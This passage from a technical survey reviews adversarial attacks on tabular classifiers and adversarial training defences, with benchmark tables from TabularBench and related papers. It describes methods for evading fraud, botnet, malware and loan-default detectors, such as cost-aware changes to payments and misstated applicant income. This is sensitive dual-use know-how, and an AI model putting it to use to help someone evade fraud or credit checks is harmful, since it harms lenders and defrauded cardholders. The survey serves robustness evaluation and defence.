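| TabTransformer | 27.1% | 38.3% | 44.4% |
| RLN | 0.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
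| VIME | 2.6% | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| STG | 55.5% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| TabNet | 6.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |

This fits how the repair works. The loan data contain features that a formula determines exactly, such as the monthly instalment, whereas the phishing rules are inequalities and if-then rules, which the repair does not handle. Adaptive steps mattered more on the patient data, where removing them raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%.

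None of these removals brings the RLN model close to the 68.3% that it keeps under CPGD. CPGD's fixed step sizes may explain the gap. With the ten iterations used in this comparison, its formula makes the first step a tenth of the budget, the second a hundredth, and so on. If the attack scales each gradient to length 1, as l2 versions of PGD usually do, the ten steps together cover at most 11% of the budget. CPGD could then barely move the row, so its failure is weak evidence of what penalties can achieve with better step sizes.

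### Why gradients failed on the botnet data

The botnet data have 756 features and 360 rules. Two of the rules each require one sum of packet counts to equal another, with 90 features involved. CAPGD's repair can recalculate a single feature from a formula, but it cannot fix an equality between two sums. Another 34 rules limit the average packet size to 1,500 bytes, and the other 324 compare statistics, such as a minimum that cannot exceed a maximum.

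To find out which rules stopped CAPGD, Simonetto and colleagues enforced one group at a time. For TabNet, with an accuracy of 96.1% before the attack, the results were:

| Rules enforced | Robust accuracy under CAPGD |
|---|---|
| Either long equality alone | 96.1% |
| All 324 comparisons | 95.3% |
| Half of the comparisons | 84.5% |
| A tenth of the comparisons | 43.0% |
| The 34 packet-size rules | 31.4% |

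Either a single long equality or a large number of simple rules is enough to block the attack, so removing any one group of constraints from the full set did not help the attack.

Gradients can still be useful on such data. FENCE also follows gradients but updates related features together, and it fooled a botnet detector almost every time on an earlier version of the same features. It had a much larger l2 budget of 16 and attacked a different network, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that CAPGD struggles because of how it handles the rules rather than because it uses gradients.

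The networks' apparent robustness on this data may also be partly due to a short search. RLN's accuracy under CAA was 94.0% with MOEVA's usual 100 generations, 24.1% with 200, and 0% with 1,000. VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0.2%. Only TabTransformer and STG remained robust after 1,000 generations, with about 95% accuracy.

### What a budget of 0.5 allows

Simonetto and colleagues chose the l2 norm because they consider it suitable for both numeric and categorical features. Their paper specifies one-hot encoding and a budget of 0.5 but does not state how the one-hot columns are scaled. Under either of the usual methods, no category could change in the main experiments:

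- If the columns keep their values of 0 and 1, switching categories is an l2 change of 1.41.
- If the columns are standardised, the switch is at least 2.83, because the standard deviation of a one-hot column is never more than 0.5.

Switching categories would fit within the budget of 0.5 only if the scaling shrank the columns to about a third of their normal size. Partial changes don't help either, because rounding needs a change of 0.71 to produce a new category. MOEVA has the same limit, because CAA rejects any row outside the budget.

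Yes-or-no features cannot change either, because going from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1, which exceeds the budget. The same is true of the length of a Lending Club loan, which is either 36 or 60 months, if the attack scales it to between 0 and 1. Yet if income is scaled from a range of 0 to 200,000, an applicant could misstate it by 100,000 and stay within the budget. CAPGD and CAA can handle categories, but these results probably measure only how well they alter numeric features.

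Simonetto and colleagues also tried other budgets. With columns of 0 and 1, a budget of 1 is still too small for a change of category, while a budget of 5 allows up to 12 of them. The largest budget should therefore reveal whether categories make the networks more vulnerable. Instead, robust accuracy under CAA sometimes rises:

| Data and network | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
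|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 23.8% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Loans, VIME | 17.0% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Loans, STG | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| Patients, TabNet | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

A perfect attack could not produce these increases, because every row within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5. For the STG loan model, the attack with a budget of 1 lowers accuracy to 38.5%, so the 48.9% at a budget of 5 overstates the model's robustness by at least ten percentage points. A simple remedy is to count a row as misclassified at a given budget if the attack succeeds at that budget or any smaller one.

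Simonetto and colleagues warn that if range rules and relations contradict each other, attacks with a large budget can produce invalid rows, which count as failures. Step size may also contribute to these failures, since CAPGD's first step is twice the budget. *TabAttackBench* found a similar problem with BIM on FT-Transformer. On MiniBooNE, a numeric physics dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. Cutting the step-size setting from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed the drop.

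A longer search can also make an attack less successful. On the loan data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that MOEVA was discarding successful rows in favour of others that did better on a different objective. With a population ten times larger, the success rate no longer fell as the search went on, but the attack took 3.4 times as long.

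A direct attack on a tree ensemble can also miss many adversarial examples that a transfer attack finds. When MOEVA directly attacked a random forest trained on the loan data, the forest's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 22.3%. Adversarial examples made for the most effective of the five neural networks reduced it to 5.3%.

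## How can an attack search over categories that have no gradient?

Categories have no intermediate values for a gradient to follow, so an attack has to choose among whole rows, and there can be very many of them.

### How many rows there are to search

With m categorical features of K values each, the number of rows that differ from the original in exactly k features is

C(m, k) · (K − 1)ᵏ.

If a row has m categorical features with K possible values each, there are C(m, k) × (K − 1)^k ways to change exactly k of them. For a loan form with 8 categorical features of 10 values each, changing three features gives 56 × 9³ = 40,824 possible rows, and an attacker with a copy of the model can test them all.

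Exhaustive search is impractical for larger inputs. Several of the papers below use IPS, a dataset of network attack reports that each list 20 events, with 1,103 possible values per event. Changing five events in a report can produce 15,504 × 1,102⁵ rows, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a million rows per second would take about 800,000 years.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best k changes is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. Their proof relies on subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. If changing feature i adds aᵢ to a total, and a contrived classifier errs only when that total equals the target, then fooling the classifier means solving subset sum.

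This hardness result applies to the worst case, and the best attack on some classifiers is easy to find. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so the best k changes are the ones with the k largest individual gains. But if changes use up different amounts of a fixed budget, even attacking logistic regression becomes the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

### Greedy search

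A greedy attack tries every single change, keeps the one that most raises the score of a wrong class, and repeats. On IPS, five rounds take about 99,000 queries. The attack can miss changes that only work together, as in this invented example of a fraudulent payment. The detector lets a payment through if its score for "genuine" exceeds 0.5, and the fraudster can change two features:

| Changed features | Score for "genuine" |
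|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Device | 0.35 |
| Billing country | 0.10 |
| Card country | 0.10 |
| Device and either country | 0.15 |
| Billing country and card country | 0.80 |

Changing only one country creates a mismatch, which looks suspicious, so greedy search changes the device instead. It then finds that no second change helps and stops at 0.35, without testing the pair of changes that works.

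*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a more careful version called forward stepwise greedy search. Each round adds one feature to a set of candidates and tests each new feature together with every subset of the earlier ones, so the search can drop a change that no longer helps. In the example, the second round adds one of the countries to the set, and the third tests both countries without the device, which gives the score of 0.80. Testing every subset takes many queries. With t features already in the set, a round takes (m − t) · K · 2ᵗ queries, and the number of subsets, 2ᵗ, passes a million after 20 rounds.

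### When greedy search is nearly optimal

Let F(S) be the highest wrong-class score that the attacker can reach by changing only features in the set S. F is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that adding a feature to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B) whenever A is part of B.

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain if it finds the best values for each set of features it considers. This guarantee doesn't apply to the payment example, because changing the card country gains nothing alone but adds 0.50 once the billing country can change too.

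The attack may fail even when the condition holds. If the wrong-class score starts at 0.10 and the best changes would raise it to 0.70, the guaranteed score is only 0.10 + 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed for an error.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and no negative output weights, where the attacker may use only replacements that raise the output of every filter. The other is a recurrent network with positive weights and a single number as its memory. Few practical models meet these conditions.

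Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, used a looser property, weak submodularity, to work out which classifiers an attacker can fool efficiently. This property allows some combinations of changes to gain more than the total of their separate gains, to an extent measured by a ratio γ. At γ = 1 returns diminish fully, and at γ = 0 some changes help only in combination, as in the payment example.

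Orsini and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for any sufficiently smooth classifier. Let M be the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, so the model errs once M reaches 0. If the best possible changes bring M exactly to 0, greedy search is guaranteed only to raise M to −e^(−γ). This is −0.37 for γ = 1 and −0.90 for γ = 0.1, and the lowest possible value of M is −1. The bound therefore does not guarantee that greedy search will find an error when one exists. It also does not apply to tree ensembles, because their output jumps at each threshold.

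Orsini and colleagues also tested a stochastic version of greedy search, which considers only a random sample of features in each round. It has a weaker theoretical guarantee but worked slightly better against all six fake-news detectors they attacked. The attacks changed up to 10% of the words in short political statements from the LIAR dataset. Full greedy search left the detectors with 7% to 20% accuracy, and the stochastic version left them with 6% to 16%. The limit of 1,000 seconds per attack may explain the difference, since full greedy search completes fewer rounds in that time.

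### Spending fewer queries

A gradient cannot say exactly what a change of category will do, but it can suggest which features matter. Wang and colleagues used it to restrict greedy search to the most sensitive features. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, add a method from the study of multi-armed bandits. The name comes from a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. In their attack, FEAT, each feature is a machine and each trial change is a play:

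1. Treat the 0s and 1s that encode the categories as continuous, compute the model's gradient, and keep the features with the largest gradients.
2. Change each of these features once and record a reward, which is higher the more the change favours a wrong class.
3. For several rounds, change the feature with the highest value of

   average reward + √(α · variance · log t / n) + log t / n,

   where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the attack has tried this feature, and α controls how much it explores.
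4. Recompute the gradients on the altered row and repeat until the model errs or the budget runs out.

The last two terms in the formula are large for features with few trials, so the attack does not settle too early on the first feature that does well.

The table gives average queries per row and success rates for FEAT and the two greedy methods:

| Data and maximum changes | Forward stepwise greedy | Greedy with gradient ranking | FEAT |
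|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 6 | 24,000; 97% | 7,000; 96% | 887; 97% |
| IPS network events, 5 | 37,000; 80% | 127; 77% | 111; 92% |
| Malware signatures, 14 | 213,256; 88% | 27,758; 80% | 5,923; 91% |
| Health records, 6 | 58,000; 84% | 35; 94% | 20; 94% |

On the network events and health records, nearly all the reduction in queries comes from ranking features by gradient, which the older greedy method already did. The bandit step contributes more on the malware data, where a version of FEAT that picks candidate features at random instead of by gradient needed 9,959 queries and succeeded 87% of the time.

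The query counts may not be fully comparable. According to Bao and colleagues' formula for FEAT's computation, the attack tests every value of each feature it selects. On IPS, that would take over 1,100 queries for a single feature, yet the reported average is 111. FEAT also ran faster, though, taking 0.28 seconds per row on IPS compared with 136 seconds for forward stepwise greedy search.

FEAT's guarantee limits how much reward it loses by trying the wrong features. The standard theory assumes that each feature's rewards are stable, but in an attack every change alters the row and therefore the effect of the next change. Bao and colleagues regularly restart the bandit step to limit this problem, but acknowledge that they have no proof that this is enough.

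### Searching a graph for the cheapest change

Greedy methods discard rows that look unpromising. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) instead search for the lowest-cost path through a graph. Each node is a valid row, and each edge is a permitted change with a cost. The attacker defines the edges, and can therefore leave out impossible changes and give a change and its reverse different costs.

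Uniform-cost search always examines the lowest-cost unexamined row next. If no change has a negative cost, the first row it finds that the model misclassifies is therefore the lowest-cost adversarial example. In the payment example, with each change costing 1, the search examines the original row, then the three single changes, then the pairs, so it finds the two countries within seven rows. On IPS, however, if the lowest-cost adversarial example needs three changes, the search must first examine about 230 million rows with two changes.

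A* search reduces this work by ranking candidates by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. It still finds the lowest-cost attack if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. For a linear model with costs measured by a norm, the distance to the decision boundary in that norm meets this condition. Suppose the model's score has to rise by 3, its largest weight is 0.5, and costs follow the l1 norm. The attack then costs at least 3 / 0.5 = 6, whichever features change. The true cost may be higher, because a category cannot change by a fraction.

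Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots. They divided each numeric feature into 20 ranges. Each change either moved a numeric feature to the next range or switched the use of an app on or off. Disguising a bot took 2.2 changes on average. The smallest total change that worked was up to 26 times the estimate from a continuous l1 distance, so treating these features as continuous can make a model look much easier to fool than it is.

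A* examined up to 32 times fewer rows than uniform-cost search. Multiplying its estimate of the remaining cost by 5 made the attack about a thousand times faster. The attack is then only guaranteed to find an example with at most five times the minimum cost, but every example it found still had the minimum cost.

The greedy variant, hill climbing, keeps only the best row at each step and does not guarantee a minimum-cost example. On the Twitter data it also found the minimum-cost example every time, but when the attacker wanted the model to be 75% confident in the wrong answer, its examples had up to 1.2 times the minimum cost. In another experiment, the classifier predicted from encrypted traffic whether someone was visiting a monitored website, and the attack protected the visitor by adding dummy packets. Hill climbing evaded the classifier on all 577 traffic records tested, adding 12 packets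 and taking 0.8 seconds on average. Adding packets at random took 0.3 seconds and nearly always worked, but needed many more packets. Success rate alone is therefore a weak test of a search method when the attacker has no fixed budget.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso built the cost-aware attack described earlier on this framework. At each step it picks the change with the largest gain in score per dollar. If another device type raises the score by 0.05 for $0.10 and a new card raises it by 0.40 for $20, the attack changes the device first, because that gains 0.5 per dollar and the card gains only 0.02. The attack restricts numeric features to a grid of values. A coarser grid makes the search faster but may miss cheaper examples.

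Keeping the 10 or 100 best rows at each step, instead of one, changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. This suggests that greedy search missed little, but the attacker could alter only a few features in these tests, so there were few combinations to miss. The attack still needs thousands of queries per row, which takes seconds for one row but is too slow for adversarial training on a whole dataset.

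### Optimising probabilities instead of categories

A gradient becomes useful again if the attack adjusts the probability of each category instead of the category itself. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, developed a probabilistic framework for attacks on discrete data. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, give each feature i its own distribution πᵢ over categories and maximise

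E[ L(θ, x′, y) ] − λ · max(0, Σᵢ −log πᵢ(xᵢ) − ζ).

The first term is the model's average loss over rows x′ drawn from the distributions. In the second, πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that feature i keeps its original value. A feature that keeps its value with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. The penalty starts once the sum exceeds ζ, which keeps the number of changes low.

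A randomly drawn category changes abruptly as the probabilities change, so the draw has no gradient. The attack replaces each draw with a Gumbel-softmax sample, a random vector that is close to one-hot but varies smoothly with the probabilities. After the optimisation, it draws 100 actual rows from the resulting probabilities and succeeds if the model misclassifies any row that is within the limit on changes.

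Suppose a gradient step moves a categorical feature from "rents" to (0.7, 0.3, 0), where the first two entries stand for "rents" and "owns". Rounding this vector to the nearest category always returns "rents". If the attack instead samples a category using the values as probabilities, about 30 of 100 draws give "owns". Sampling also gives the model vectors close to real categories during the search, instead of blends.

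The method can still miss changes that help only together, because it draws each feature independently and cannot represent "change both countries or neither". In the payment example, if each country changes with probability p and the device stays the same, the expected score is 0.30 − 0.4p + 0.9p², which falls until p reaches 0.22 and then rises. Gradient steps therefore lead back to the original row if p starts below 0.22, and to the successful pair if it starts above. Independent draws can also break relations between features, such as the rule that SSH requires TCP, so the attack would need a separate validity check.

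Xu and colleagues compared success rates and average running times on IPS and on DNA sequences with 60 positions. Both rival methods first select the most influential features, then search them either exhaustively or greedily:

| Data and maximum changes | Exhaustive on selected features | Greedy on selected features | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, 2 | 81.2%; 2,028 s | 71.3%; 38 s | 80.5%; 14 s |
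| IPS, 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2%; 43 s | 96.6%; 15 s |
| DNA, 5 | 92.6%; 8 s | 83.7%; 1 s | 92.9%; 3 s |

The probabilistic attack roughly matches exhaustive search, and its running time hardly grows with the number of changes. On the small DNA problem, exhaustive search is nearly as fast.

### Mixed rows when only the label is visible

All of these attacks except uniform-cost search need the model's scores or gradients, and most handle only categories. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed a decision-based attack for mixed rows. It has four stages:

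1. **Ranking.** SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, determine which features the attack changes most often.
2. **Expansion.** The attack makes larger and larger random changes until the label flips. Numeric features move by random amounts, and categories tend to switch to others with similar absolute SHAP values.
3. **Bisection.** It repeatedly halves the gap between the last row with the original label and the first row with a different one.
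4. **Refinement.** It moves features back towards their original values one at a time, and keeps each move only if the label stays wrong.

Ordering categories by absolute SHAP value lets an attack step from one to the next, but it can put categories with opposite effects in the same position. For example, a housing status that raises the score by 0.3 would share a position with one that lowers it by 0.3.

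The attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of rows across five datasets and eight model setups, including XGBoost, CatBoost and random forests. On credit card applications, it succeeded 95.8% of the time against XGBoost and 97.4% against logistic regression.

These rates are weaker evidence about robustness than they seem. Kazoom and colleagues do not report how large the successful changes were, and an attack that can make changes of any size can turn almost any row into a typical member of another class. The problem is especially clear in two of the datasets, where the features fully determine the answer. One task is to predict who won a finished game of noughts and crosses, and the other is which way a scale tips, given its weights and their distances. A change that flips an accurate model's prediction on these tasks has usually changed the correct answer too. One of the models, a language model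 without fine-tuning, classified only 22% of the noughts-and-crosses boards correctly before any attack.

An iteration can involve several queries, so the average of 3 to 10 iterations per attack may understate the number of queries. Estimating SHAP values also requires many model outputs or a substitute model, which matters to an attacker who sees only "approve" or "reject".

### Comparing the methods

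| Method | Guarantee | Reported effort per row | Access needed | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | Cheapest example | Up to 32 times as many rows as A* | Labels | Categorical; numeric in steps |
| A* search | Cheapest example, if the estimate is never too high | Fewer rows, but each estimate takes time | Model weights | Categorical; numeric in steps |
| Hill climbing | None | 0.8 seconds on web traffic | Scores | Categorical; numeric in steps |
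| Forward stepwise greedy | Near-best score if returns diminish | 24,000 to 213,000 queries | Scores | Categorical |
| FEAT | Limited loss if rewards are stable | 20 to 5,900 queries | Scores and gradients | Categorical |
| Probabilistic attack | None | 3 to 19 seconds | Gradients | Categorical |
| *Boundary on the Table* | No single step back improves the result | 3 to 10 iterations | Labels and SHAP values | Mixed |

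The genetic search MOEVA also needs only the model's scores and handles rows that mix categorical and numeric features, but it has no guarantee. Most of the query savings were measured on text, event logs and health records with hundreds or thousands of possible changes. On a loan form where an applicant can alter only a few categories, an evaluator with a copy of the model can try every combination. This exhaustive search finds any adversarial example those categories allow, without assuming diminishing returns.

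## Does adversarial training protect neural networks on tables?

An attack that finds adversarial examples can also supply them for training. The largest test of this defence on tables is TabularBench, in which Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of five types, with and without adversarial training. They attacked each one with CAA, the combined gradient and genetic attack, at an l2 budget of 0.5. The networks had to find the rows of one class in each of five datasets:

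| Data | Rows | Features | Rules | Class to find, and its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | botnet connections, 0.7% |
| Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | loans not repaid, 20% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | malicious programs, 55% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | phishing addresses, 50% |
| Intensive-care patients | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | patients who die, 9% |

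CAA attacks only rows of this class, and TabularBench computes accuracy on the same rows. Its reported accuracy is therefore recall, the share of the class that the model correctly identifies. For example, TabularBench reports 69.5% clean accuracy on loans for an ordinary TabTransformer. That is the share of defaults the network detects, while its accuracy over all loans is 63.3%.

A model can raise its recall by flagging more rows of every kind, so the table below also gives the share of harmless rows that each network flags. These shares are calculated from the overall accuracy and recall that Simonetto and colleagues report for unaltered data.

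| Data and network | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Harmless rows flagged, ordinary training | Harmless rows flagged, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% | 38% | 45% |
| Loans, RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 37% | 39% |
| Loans, VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% | 36% | 35% |
| Loans, STG | 53.6% | 12.1% | 36% | 6% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
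| Phishing, STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

Adversarial training succeeds most clearly with RLN on the loan data, where it raises robust accuracy from zero to 63% and the share of good borrowers rejected by only two percentage points. TabTransformer gains as much robust accuracy, but its share of good borrowers rejected rises by seven points. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing is the highest figure in the table but the least useful, because the network also flags most legitimate addresses.

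The paper states that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in every case, but STG is an exception. On loans it became reluctant to flag anything, and caught only 15.6% of defaults even with no attack, compared with 66.4% before. The attack disguised about a fifth of the defaults that STG caught under either kind of training. On the patient data, STG's robust accuracy fell from 63.8% to 45.2%. (The paper's summary table lists 50.3% for the ordinary network, which seems to be VIME's figure copied by mistake.)

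The malware and botnet results are weaker evidence of how well the defence works. On malware, all five networks already kept at least 92% accuracy without it. On botnet traffic, VIME's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 94.0%. However, the earlier CAA experiments suggest that high botnet scores partly reflect a short genetic search, and that a budget of 0.5 is probably too small to change any category.

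### Models that flag every row

Seventeen of the networks in TabularBench keep exactly 100% robust accuracy. One is a TabNet loan model that combined adversarial training with synthetic rows from a generator called GOGGLE. It rejects every applicant, so an attacker cannot find a default that it approves. Its precision, the share of flagged loans that really default, is 20.1%, the same as the share of defaults in the data. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, is 0.

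The other 16 fit the same explanation, since all have a recall of 100% and a coefficient below 0.01. Conversely, after adversarial training without synthetic rows, TabNet approves almost every loan, so its robust accuracy is 0%, while its accuracy over all loans is 79.9%.

Some of these networks can still distinguish risky loans from safe ones. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen default a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repaid loan. The TabNet model that rejects everyone has an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.722 for an ordinary TabNet. Its failure therefore comes largely from the cut-off between approval and rejection. A lender could choose a better cut-off, but would then have to measure robustness again. Other collapsed networks have also lost the ability to rank cases by risk. VIME trained with synthetic patients from a generator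 called CTGAN has an AUC of 0.48, about the same as guessing.

Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the synthetic data. They compared loans generated by WGAN, which they linked to the collapse, with loans from two generators they considered healthy, and found no property that explained the difference. Their detailed results suggest that the network type matters more. On loans, every TabNet has a coefficient below 0.04, whichever generator supplied the extra rows, except the one with ordinary training and no synthetic data. All networks of other types have coefficients of at least 0.17.

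The paper's main charts leave out the collapsed models, but a ranking by robust accuracy can still place a model that raises too many false alarms near the top. In a 2024 screenshot of the public leaderboard, the top STG model for botnet traffic has 98.3% robust accuracy but 1.3% precision, or about 78 false alarms for every botnet connection it finds. The leaderboard is open to new models and defences. TabularBench's documentation, like the paper, lists five datasets and five network types.

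### Adding synthetic rows

TabularBench also tested whether adding synthetic training data helps. Five of its six methods for producing this data are generative networks that learn to imitate the real rows. The sixth, Cutmix, combines a random half of one row's features with the remaining features of another row of the same class. The resulting row could pair one applicant's income with another's loan-to-income ratio. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and adversarial training altered half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones.

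On the loan data, adversarial training alone gave VIME 10.4% robust accuracy. Adding rows from TVAE, a generator based on an autoencoder, raised this to 66.1%, while the share of good borrowers rejected rose only from 35% to 39%. The same rows barely helped RLN, whose robust accuracy went from 63.0% to 64.3%, and rows from GOGGLE cut it to 32.0%. No method of adding rows was best throughout, though Cutmix, the simplest, came first in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset.

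Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CTGAN is best for performance on unaltered data. On loans, they probably reach this conclusion because they measure performance by recall. For every network type except TabNet, CTGAN raises the recall of ordinary models but slightly lowers their AUC, so the models catch more defaults mainly by rejecting more people. STG's recall rises from 66% to 84%, while its accuracy over all loans falls from 65% to 50%.

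Synthetic rows can also help against larger changes. On the phishing dataset, the most robust TabNet trained with both synthetic rows and adversarial training kept more than 40% robust accuracy when the perturbation budget rose from 0.5 to 5, while TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to zero.

### What a constraint-blind test hides

TabularBench reports each network's accuracy on unaltered rows, under an attack that follows the rules, and under an attack that ignores them. The ordinary TabTransformer for loans scores 69.5%, 7.9% and 69.5%, respectively.

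The constraint-blind attack does less harm, despite having more freedom, because the benchmark replaces any invalid row with the original and counts the attack as a failure. The attack probably fooled the network often, but with loans whose monthly instalment did not match the amount, rate and term. Its score of 69.5% therefore shows that it produced no useful rows, and does not measure the network's resistance to valid ones.

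The same happened with all 70 loan models. For each of them, accuracy under the constraint-blind attack is within 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy. Choosing a model by this score would be a serious mistake:

| Loan model | Constraint-blind attack | Constraint-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| VIME, ordinary training with CTGAN rows | 77.3% | 1.8% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 73.9% | 70.3% |

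On phishing, where the rules are simpler, the constraint-blind attack had some success, reducing an ordinary TabTransformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 82.5%. The constraint-aware attack reduced it to 8.9%. After adversarial training, accuracy was almost the same under the constraint-blind attack (57.8%) as under the constraint-aware one (56.7%).

### Training on changes that an attacker can make

An attack that ignores the data's constraints might still be useful for training, since it is often faster and needs no list of rules. *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. For some tasks, unrealistic examples protected a model as well as realistic ones did, but for others they gave only a limited improvement. A defender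 therefore has to test the hardened model against realistic attacks, even if it was trained on unrealistic ones.

Realistic examples are harder to produce when the model uses features computed from many rows, such as the total spent on a card in the last hour. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that changes only what a fraudster controls and then updates the features derived from it. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200 and the fraudster lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. If the fraudster switches to another card, the count of recent payments on the card resets to 1.

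Changing the time of a payment is more difficult, because the totals for the last hour then cover different payments. Recomputing every total during training would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate them. For busy merchants, they look up the average total at the new time, since one payment hardly affects it. For cards with few payments, they use a regression model and drop the features it predicts poorly.

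Training then repeats these steps:

1. Select some of the fraudulent payments.
2. Search for the changes that most reduce each payment's fraud score within a cost limit.
3. Update the derived features.
4. Continue training with the altered payments in place of the originals.
5. Attack a separate set of payments, and stop once performance on it no longer improves.

The costs came from interviews with fraud experts and add up to 100. Hiding the network address costs 3, changing the location costs 4, shifting the time costs up to 18, changing the amount costs up to 26, and using a completely different card costs 49. Melo and colleagues describe these values as illustrative.

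They tested the method on about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Their model was an ensemble of boosted trees, but the attack needs only the model's scores, so it could also generate adversarial examples for training a neural network. They measured performance by AUC restricted to false-alarm rates of up to 1%, the range in which fraud teams usually work. Adversarial training lowered this AUC by 4% to 7% on unaltered payments, but it prevented a loss of about 30% under moderate attacks and a fall to the level of guessing under the most aggressive ones.

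Adversarial training worked best against attacks like those used in training. A model trained with a cost limit of 30, which rules out new cards, resisted small changes better than models trained with higher limits. Melo and colleagues used the same kinds of change and the same costs in training and testing, so the results do not show how the model would handle a fraudster who could make other kinds of change or faced different costs.

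### When an attack makes a model more accurate

Melo and colleagues point out that performance under attack cannot exceed performance on unaltered data, because their search never makes a fraudulent payment easier to detect. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, from September 2026, reports results in which performance is higher under attack than on unaltered data.

The study used almost 400,000 Lending Club loans and three models: logistic regression, a plain neural network and a transformer. Attacks could change only details that an applicant might misstate, such as income and debt. FGSM and PGD could move each scaled numeric feature by up to 0.1. The study also used DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum. For adversarial training, the researchers mixed 80% unaltered loans with 20% altered ones.

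| Model and training | Test loans | Defaults caught | Repaid loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on FGSM | Unaltered | 68.4% | 88.6% |
| Transformer, trained on FGSM | FGSM | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| Logistic regression, trained on FGSM | Unaltered | 71.0% | 86.0% |
| Logistic regression, trained on FGSM | FGSM | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Transformer, trained on noise | Unaltered | 72.5% | 86.1% |
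| Transformer, trained on noise | Noise | 70.3% | 84.0% |

After training on FGSM, the transformer catches far more defaults when the applicants try to hide them. This may be because the attacks altered only defaults. That would also explain why FGSM, PGD and DeepFool do not change the share of repaid loans that a model approves (last column). The study's settings support this reading, since all three attacks push loans towards the class "fully paid".

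An altered row is then always a default, so the alteration reveals the class. FGSM moves every feature it can change at once, by the same fixed step. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000, the step is 20,000. A model trained on such rows can learn to treat this pattern as a sign of default. Salt-and-pepper noise affects both classes, as the last two rows show, and training on it brings no such gain.

The study partly acknowledges this. It says that FGSM and PGD introduce a shift that the trained model learns to recognise, which makes altered defaults easier to separate. It still counts the higher scores as robustness.

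Another flaw is that the researchers must have altered the loans to fool a different model from the one they tested, most likely the one with ordinary training. The logistic regression results show this. In a linear model, each feature pushes the score in a fixed direction, so an FGSM step computed for that model can only make a default look safer. An attack on the tested model therefore could not have raised the share of defaults caught from 71.0% to 86.8%. An attacker facing the hardened model would compute a new attack for it, and the study does not measure how well the model would resist that attack.

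A fair test would compute the attack separately for each model. It would also apply similar changes to some repaid loans, to see whether the model rejects honest applicants with the same pattern. Until then, the study's advice to train on a mixture of attacks has little support, because it rests on the same altered loans. A repeat of the method on loans from Prosper, another lender, shows the same sign of trouble. The plain network trained on PGD has a higher AUC under PGD (0.822) than on unaltered loans (0.703).

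The results for undefended models are more credible. FGSM reduced the share of defaults that the ordinary transformer caught from 75.9% to 65.6%. But even the clean results are hard to compare with other work, because all three models reach an AUC of about 0.90, while those in TabularBench reach about 0.72 on loans from the same lender. The credit study uses zip codes, whereas TabularBench leaves out addresses as too detailed, but the credit study does not test whether this explains the gap.

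### Are attention-based networks more robust?

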